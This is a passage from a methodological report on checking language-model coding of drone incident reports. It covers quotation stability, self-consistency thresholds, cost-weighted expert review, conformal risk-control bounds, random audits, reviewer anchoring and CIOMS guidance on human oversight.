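Deleting the quoted passage is a better test. In the drone report, an analyst would remove "The video link froze for several seconds" and run the prompt another ten times. If "communication failure" disappears, the label depended on that sentence. If it stays in all ten runs, the label depended on something else, either another passage or the model's general tendency to assign it. The analyst should also delete an unrelated sentence of similar length in a separate test, because any edit can change the output.

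In *Improved Evidence Extraction for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used deletion for a different purpose, to collect evidence that a model had missed the first time. They asked three older models whether a document contradicted itself and, if so, which sentences were inconsistent. After each "yes", they deleted the cited sentences and asked again, until the model answered "no".

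Their figures also suggest that GPT-4o's citations may not always have been faithful. If GPT-4o had changed its answer as soon as the cited sentences were removed, no document would have needed more than one retry. The average was 2.92, even though half of the documents had no inconsistent sentence and the rest had exactly one, so GPT-4o must often have kept answering "yes" after the sentences it cited were removed. The reported accuracy also implies that it answered "yes" on about 40% of the consistent documents, so it leaned towards that answer. This doesn't prove that the citations were unfaithful, because in each round GPT-4o may have found another sentence that looked inconsistent, or the one it had missed.

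None of the studies described in this section directly tests whether the model based its label on the passage it quoted. Even a clear result from such a test would not show whether the label is correct. For example, if deleting "the drone drifted into a mast" made the model drop the label "propulsion failure", the quotation would be faithful, but the label would still be unsupported.

### The missing comparison with correctness

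To use evidence stability for triage, an analyst needs to know whether labels with shifting quotations are wrong more often than labels with stable ones. None of these studies measures this. Shergadwala compared justifications between runs but had no known correct answers. Goodman and colleagues had known correct answers and checked quotations, but didn't compare the quotations between runs. These studies therefore provide no basis for stating a capture rate for evidence stability or choosing its threshold.

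Tan and colleagues measure how often a model cites the right sentence when its answer is right. Llama 3 70B, the weakest of their models, detected only 22.5% of the inconsistent documents, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4o, but it was better at naming the right sentence in the documents it did detect, possibly because it flagged only obvious cases. The measure is fairly close to what a reviewer needs, but it covers only answers known to be right, and a reviewer has to judge from the evidence whether an answer is right.

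It isn't clear whether labels with stable evidence would be more or less accurate. The model may quote different passages across runs because it is guessing, as with "inadequate training" in the drone report, or because several passages support the label, as with "poor coordination". If the model assigns a label whenever it sees a certain keyword, the evidence would be perfectly stable even when the label is wrong. These effects could cancel out on average, in which case the signal might work only for some factors.

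Testing whether unstable quotations indicate wrong labels requires a set of expert-coded reports and about ten runs on each. The most useful comparison is among labels that every run assigns, because self-consistency cannot distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. If 10% of these unanimous labels are wrong, and the quotations are unstable for 40% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, a study would need about 500 unanimous labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the same assumptions, flagging labels with unstable quotations would catch 40% of the errors that self-consistency missed, but only 18% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

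## Setting the threshold and organising expert review

A threshold that suits one model and one kind of report may fail on another, so an analyst has to set it on a labelled sample of the reports the project will cover. Experts code the sample without seeing the model's answers. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on AI in drug-safety monitoring from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, also recommends this, to avoid confirmation bias. The model then codes the same sample with the prompt, temperature and number of runs planned for the full project.

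### Two thresholds and what they cost

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 extractions, each the majority code of ten runs. A hundred of them concern critical factors, such as a lost control link, where a wrong code could hide a serious hazard. All figures in this example are invented.

| Runs that agree | Extractions | Wrong | Wrong on critical factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 760 | 38 | 4 |
| 8 or 9 | 140 | 28 | 3 |
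| 7 or fewer | 100 | 44 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 11 |

On the risk-coverage curve, the error rate is 11.0% if every extraction passes without review. Flagging extractions with agreement below 0.8 leaves 90% in the passed set, with an error rate of 7.3%. Flagging all extractions without unanimous agreement leaves 76%, with an error rate of 5.0%. The 0.8 threshold catches 40% of the errors, about the same as the 39.8% measured on financial exam questions.

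Suppose that a review takes six minutes and costs €10. A missed error costs €30 on an ordinary factor and €1,000 on a critical one. For now, assume that the expert corrects every error they review.

| Rule | Reviews | Expert hours | Errors missed (critical) | Cost if every error costs €30 | Cost weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag below 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 66 (7) | €2,980 | €9,770 |
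| Flag below 1.0 | 240 | 24 | 38 (4) | €3,540 | €7,420 |
| Flag ordinary factors below 0.8 and review all critical factors | 190 | 19 | 59 (0) | €3,670 | €3,670 |

If all errors are weighted equally, the lower threshold gives the smaller loss. Weighting errors by severity favours the higher threshold, but using a single threshold for all factors is still a poor choice. Reviewing every critical factor and only the least consistent ordinary ones takes fewer hours than reviewing every factor on which the runs disagree, and it halves the loss.

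The reason is that a review pays for itself when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the extraction is wrong, $L$ the cost of missing the error and $c$ the cost of the review. On a critical factor, a €10 review pays if more than 1% of the codes are wrong. In the sample, 4 of the 76 unanimous codes on critical factors are wrong. That is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%, so review pays even at the bottom of the range. On an ordinary factor, the error rate would have to be above 33%.

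Nobody knows exactly what a missed error costs, so it helps to work out how far off the estimate could be before the choice of rule would change. Compared with the 0.8 threshold, the split rule adds 90 reviews and catches seven more errors. It is the better choice if a missed critical error costs more than about €130.

When expert time is fixed, the analyst can rank extractions by expected loss avoided per hour. A unanimous code on a critical factor has a 5% chance of being wrong, and reviewing it avoids an expected loss of about €53. When seven or fewer runs agree on a code for an ordinary factor, the code has a 44% chance of being wrong, but reviewing it avoids only about €13.

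*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same argument for language-model output in general. Its ranking also depends on whether a reviewer can act on the error, which an expert often can't if the incident report is ambiguous. When reviewers could check 20% of cases in the paper's benchmark, this ranking reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. It did better on another measure, which depends on the paper's assumptions about how readily reviewers can act on each type of error.

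### Bounding the error rate of the passed set

The 5.0% error rate above was measured on the sample. The rate in the full project's passed set could be higher, both by chance and because the analyst chose the threshold after seeing where the errors fell. *Risk-control* methods set the threshold by a rule that allows for chance and limits the error rate to a stated value $\alpha$. Many of them come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

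Some limits are expensive whatever the method. If a share $\mu$ of all extractions is wrong, even a perfect signal that flagged nothing but errors would have to flag at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this before anything else. With 11% of extractions wrong and a limit of 5%, the minimum is 6.3%. Self-consistency had to flag 24% to reach 5.0%, and it can't reach 3% at all, because 5% of the unanimous codes are wrong.

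Self-consistency is still a reasonable score to start with. Kotte tested up to six scores on eight datasets with open-weight models, and self-consistency had the highest AUROC on seven of them (0.60 to 0.82). The exception was JSON extraction, where a token-probability score reached 0.82 and self-consistency reached 0.73. When no individual score met a limit, combining the scores never met it either.

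The simplest risk-control rule takes the lowest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \text{errors at or above } t}{1 + \text{extractions at or above } t} \le \alpha$$

With a limit of 10%, the sample allows a threshold of 0.8, because 67/901 is 7.4%. With a limit of 5%, even unanimity narrowly fails, because 39/761 is 5.1%, so every extraction goes to an expert. If future extractions resemble the sample, this rule keeps the *expected* error rate within the limit, averaged over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. The true error rate for the sample actually drawn may exceed the limit.

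A method called Learn-Then-Test offers a stronger guarantee. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate of the passed set is above the limit. At a threshold of 0.8, 900 extractions in the sample pass and 66 of them are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the expected number of errors would be 90, and a count as low as 66 would occur less than 1% of the time. The threshold therefore qualifies, even after a correction for testing several thresholds. The analyst can set the method so that the true error rate is within the limit for at least 90% of the samples they could have drawn.

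*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses Learn-Then-Test on financial documents and sets a separate bound for each type of field. Incident coding also needs separate bounds, because an overall error rate of 5% could combine 2% on "communication failure" with 30% on "inadequate supervision".

#### What the guarantee costs on real documents

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested these rules on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Gurram works for the company Zasti AI. Only 49% of the fields were correct, so by Kotte's formula a limit of 10% requires flagging at least 46% of them. The scores combined self-consistency over three runs with the model's stated confidence and checks of whether the value appears on the receipt. Gurram split the receipts at random into calibration and test halves 40 times:

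| Guarantee, with a limit of 10% | Fields passed | Error rate of passed set | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over samples | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for fields from one receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, treating whole receipts as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

An organisation that relied on the average guarantee would have exceeded its limit almost half the time. Greater certainty accounts for only part of the drop from 31.8% to 17.1%, because the top row also uses a more powerful score. With the simpler score used in the other rows, the method passed 21.2% under the average guarantee. The bottom row makes the most realistic assumption, but the method passed nothing in nearly half of the splits.

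Gurram also identifies three mistakes that make a bound unreliable, all of which could easily occur in incident coding. One is treating extractions from the same document as independent. Errors cluster within documents, so the fields carried only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would have. A thousand extractions from 100 incident reports therefore provide less information than a thousand from 1,000 reports.

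Another is to train a combined score and choose its threshold on the same labelled data. This passed 41.6% of the fields, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the share of fields passed to 26.6%.

The last problem is tied scores, which no threshold can separate. When Gurram removed the only fine-grained signal, the share that passed with a guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. An analyst who relies on self-consistency alone always has this problem, because all unanimous extractions get the same score.

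### Changes that break the bound

All these guarantees depend on the labelled sample and the future extractions coming from the same process. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. Every new dataset had a base error rate of at least 40%, so the tests represent a drastic change and are weaker evidence about small ones. A method that adjusted its threshold as results came in did no better.

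In incident coding, a new model version, an edited prompt, a different temperature or number of runs, or a new reporting form could invalidate the threshold. If only the model or the prompt has changed, the experts' labels still apply, and the analyst can reset the threshold by running the new set-up on the same reports. If the reports or the coding manual have changed, experts need to label a new sample. The analyst should keep part of the sample out of all prompt development, since a prompt tuned on the labelled reports will perform better on them than on new ones.

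Changing the model can change the expert workload even if the error rate stays within the limit. Gurram repeated the procedure, including calibration, on receipt fields extracted by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The average error rate was 9.3%, within the limit, but 16.7% of fields passed, compared with 32.6% for Sonnet with the same type of score. The extra expert review may therefore cost more than a cheaper model saves.

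CIOMS recommends directing human checks at whatever has changed, and suggests keeping a set of known inputs and outputs to run after each modification. Such a set is good for catching a sudden failure, but a few dozen cases are too few to show whether the error rate has risen from 5% to 8%.

### Random audits of the passed set

Experts who see only flagged extractions learn nothing about errors in the ones that passed. If a software update made the model misread a common phrase in every run, the number of flags might even fall. To find such errors, experts have to check a random sample of the extractions that passed.

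The size of the audit depends on the claim it has to support. If an expert checks $n$ extractions and finds no errors, the highest error rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With no errors among 300 extractions, the limit is about 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

Most passed sets will contain more errors than that, and the analyst then needs an estimate of the rate. To estimate a rate near 6% to within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, the required number is

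$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}{0.02^2} \approx 540$$

This assumes that the extractions are independent. If the expert checks many extractions per report and errors cluster as they did on Gurram's receipts, the same precision requires about 1,080 extractions. Checking one extraction per report largely avoids this problem, but the expert then has to read more reports.

A simple random sample contains few critical factors if they are rare. The analyst can sample them more heavily, but must then weight the results. Suppose the passed set has 500 extractions on critical factors and 9,500 on ordinary ones. An audit finds 4 errors in 200 of the critical extractions and 15 in 300 of the others. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 3.8%, while weighting the two rates by group size gives 4.85%.

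Audits can also expose problems with the labels used to set the threshold. In Gurram's study, software compared each field with a reference value and marked almost 10% of the passed fields as wrong. Three annotators then checked 149 passed fields and found only two errors (1.3%, 95% interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Gurram explains that the software was too strict, as 21% of the errors it recorded were correct values. If that share also applied to the passed fields, their error rate would fall only to about 8%. Strictness can explain the rest of the gap only if false errors were much more common among the passed fields than elsewhere, which is plausible but needs a direct check.

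Finding one error in an audit often helps the analyst find others. If the model has coded "frozen video" as a communication failure, contrary to the manual's definition, the analyst can search the whole passed set for similar wording and correct every case. Audit results should therefore include the cause of each error as well as the number of errors.

CIOMS suggests starting with a high proportion of human review and reducing it as results from sampled output justify doing so. The criteria for reducing review should be set before deployment. If the system starts to miss serious cases, for example, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case the system has classified as non-serious until the problem is understood and fixed.

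### Omissions and severe incidents

An audit of extractions can't find omissions. To find those, the expert has to sample whole reports, code them from scratch and only then compare the result with the model's list. If the model answers "present" or "absent" for every factor, the analyst can also audit a sample of the "absent" codes.

Finding rare omissions through random checks takes a lot of reading. If the model has missed "inadequate training" in 1% of the reports it coded "absent", an analyst who reads 300 of them at random will find about three omissions. A targeted search can be much more efficient. The analyst might search reports without a training factor for "briefed", "first flight" or "not familiar with", or look for reports whose metadata records an injury that the model didn't code. If 10% of the reports returned contain an omission, the analyst will find about 30 by reading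 300.

Such a search doesn't give the overall omission rate because it misses cases with unusual wording. CIOMS warns of the same problem when developers use search rules to collect test cases. The model may be good at finding the same cases as the rules, which makes its recall look too high. An analyst needs the search to find omissions and a random sample to estimate how many remain.

Some reports should go to an expert regardless of the signals, such as those involving a death, a serious injury or a near-collision with a crewed aircraft. These reports are few, and each could influence a safety decision. The trigger should come from a field that a person filled in, because otherwise a report would miss this review if the model missed the injury. The trigger should also be as concrete as possible. "Severe" is too vague a criterion, since two reviewers rating the severity of harm in the MIT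 AI Risk Initiative's study had a weighted kappa of only 0.31.

### Whether reviewers correct what they see

The cost example is based on experts correcting every error they review. If they correct only 70%, the split rule leaves another 12 errors uncorrected on ordinary factors and about three on critical ones. This doubles its cost from €3,670 to about €7,330.

Showing reviewers the model's label could have this effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled deliberately ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model, and the suggestions anchored their answers. The paper leaves open whether specialists would be less susceptible, or would reject a suggestion when they should. But the result is a particular concern for flagged extractions, since many of them are ambiguous too.

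Showing experts the model's label can also help them. In Goodman and colleagues' care-facility study, the model was right in more than half of its disagreements with the reviewers. Experts who code the report before seeing the model's answer can benefit from it without being anchored by it. This takes longer than confirming a label, so it makes most sense for critical factors and for the labelled sample, where anchored experts would make the model look more accurate than it is.

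Quotations may also anchor reviewers by directing them to one sentence. In the care-facility study, an expert who read only "rehab medication report" might have missed the line that contradicted it. None of these studies measures this effect. Highlighting the quotation within the full report would at least let the reviewer see any contrary evidence.

#### Displaying the variation between runs

Software can also show the expert where the runs disagree. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) is an early interface of this kind for longer texts. It splits an answer into claims, marks how well other samples support each one, and lets the user open the sentences that agree with it or contradict it.

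Before building it, the researchers watched five people compare samples by hand. One said they would trust the model if the first three samples agreed, and would look at only three even if they had ten. When samples disagreed, two participants trusted a claim if more samples supported it than contradicted it, another rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, and a fourth accepted missing claims but not contradictory ones. Because the participants applied three different rules, the coding manual should state how reviewers are to treat a label that appears in six of ten runs.

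Cheng, Sachan and colleagues then tested the interface with ten people, who checked text from the older model InstructGPT. The participants often moved between samples to look for evidence, and the researchers conclude that the system helped participants verify the text. The test is too small to show how many more errors expert coders would correct with such a display. A reviewer who sees ten matching quotations might also become too confident.

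#### Vigilance when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss errors that are very rare, which CIOMS calls the "low prevalence effect". In the cost example, a reviewer finds an error in 44% of the extractions on which seven or fewer runs agree, but in only 5% of the unanimous ones. Someone auditing the passed set therefore has good reason to expect the next case to be correct, and may read it less carefully. None of these studies tests whether knowing that a case was not flagged makes reviewers even less careful, or by how much, so an organisation would have to measure this with its own reviewers.

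One way is to put passed extractions into the same queue as flagged ones without marking which is which. Another is to plant known errors. CIOMS suggests inserting simulated false positives in a training environment to counter *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. If a reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 90%. If this reviewer then finds no errors in an audit of 300 extractions, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.2%, rather than the 1% that would apply if they caught every error. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or the detection rate will be misleading. Someone must also remove the planted errors from the data afterwards.

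### When the experts disagree

A flag can also reveal that the category itself is unclear. To find out, two experts code a sample of flagged extractions independently. Suppose they do this for 60 flags on "inadequate training", a factor that is either present or absent:

| Result | Extractions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts reject the model's code | 18 | The model is wrong |
| Both experts confirm it | 20 | The flag was a false alarm |
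| The experts differ | 22 | The category or the report is unclear |

If only one of these experts had reviewed the cases, the analyst would have counted about 29 model errors instead of 18, because a single expert would have disagreed with the model on about half of the 22 disputed cases. The analyst might then have spent time revising the prompt when the definition was the problem.

Discussing the 22 cases may produce a rule, such as coding "inadequate training" only when the report mentions training, qualifications or a briefing. The rule also applies to the passed set, where the model may have consistently interpreted the code differently. Once the manual changes, experts also have to update the labels in the calibration sample.

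Disagreement among experts also limits how low the measured error rate can go. If experts would split evenly on 10% of the extractions, even a model that was right on all the others would appear to be wrong 5% of the time when checked against any single expert. A 3% limit would then be unreachable for reasons unrelated to the model, unless those extractions happened to be flagged.

The right boundary may depend on how the data will be used. CIOMS gives the example of software that detects duplicate reports of one drug reaction. The software can flag suspected duplicates liberally if a person will check each pair, but should be more cautious if it deletes them automatically. Similarly, an analyst looking for early signs of a hazard can define a factor broadly, but an analyst comparing the factor's frequency between years needs a narrower and more stable definition.

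### Official guidance

CIOMS describes human oversight as a range, from AI that prepares material for a person to a nearly automatic system that people monitor. Between these, it mentions a system that passes cases that are difficult for it to a specialist, which is the aim of flagging. It also lists confidence scores as a possible safeguard and recommends testing how stable a system's output is across repeated analyses.

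On how much oversight a use requires, CIOMS cites draft guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025. The guidance rates risk by how much the model influences a decision and by the consequences if the decision is wrong. By this standard, model-coded factors need less checking when they are used to suggest topics for a safety meeting than when they are the main evidence for leaving a procedure unchanged.

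The CIOMS report is a non-binding consensus of experts from regulators, industry and universities. It is about medicines, as are the common principles for AI that the European Medicines Agency and the FDA set in January 2026 (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). The report's advice on sampling and reviewers should carry over to drone or shipping incidents, but an organisation in those fields still has to check what its own regulator requires.
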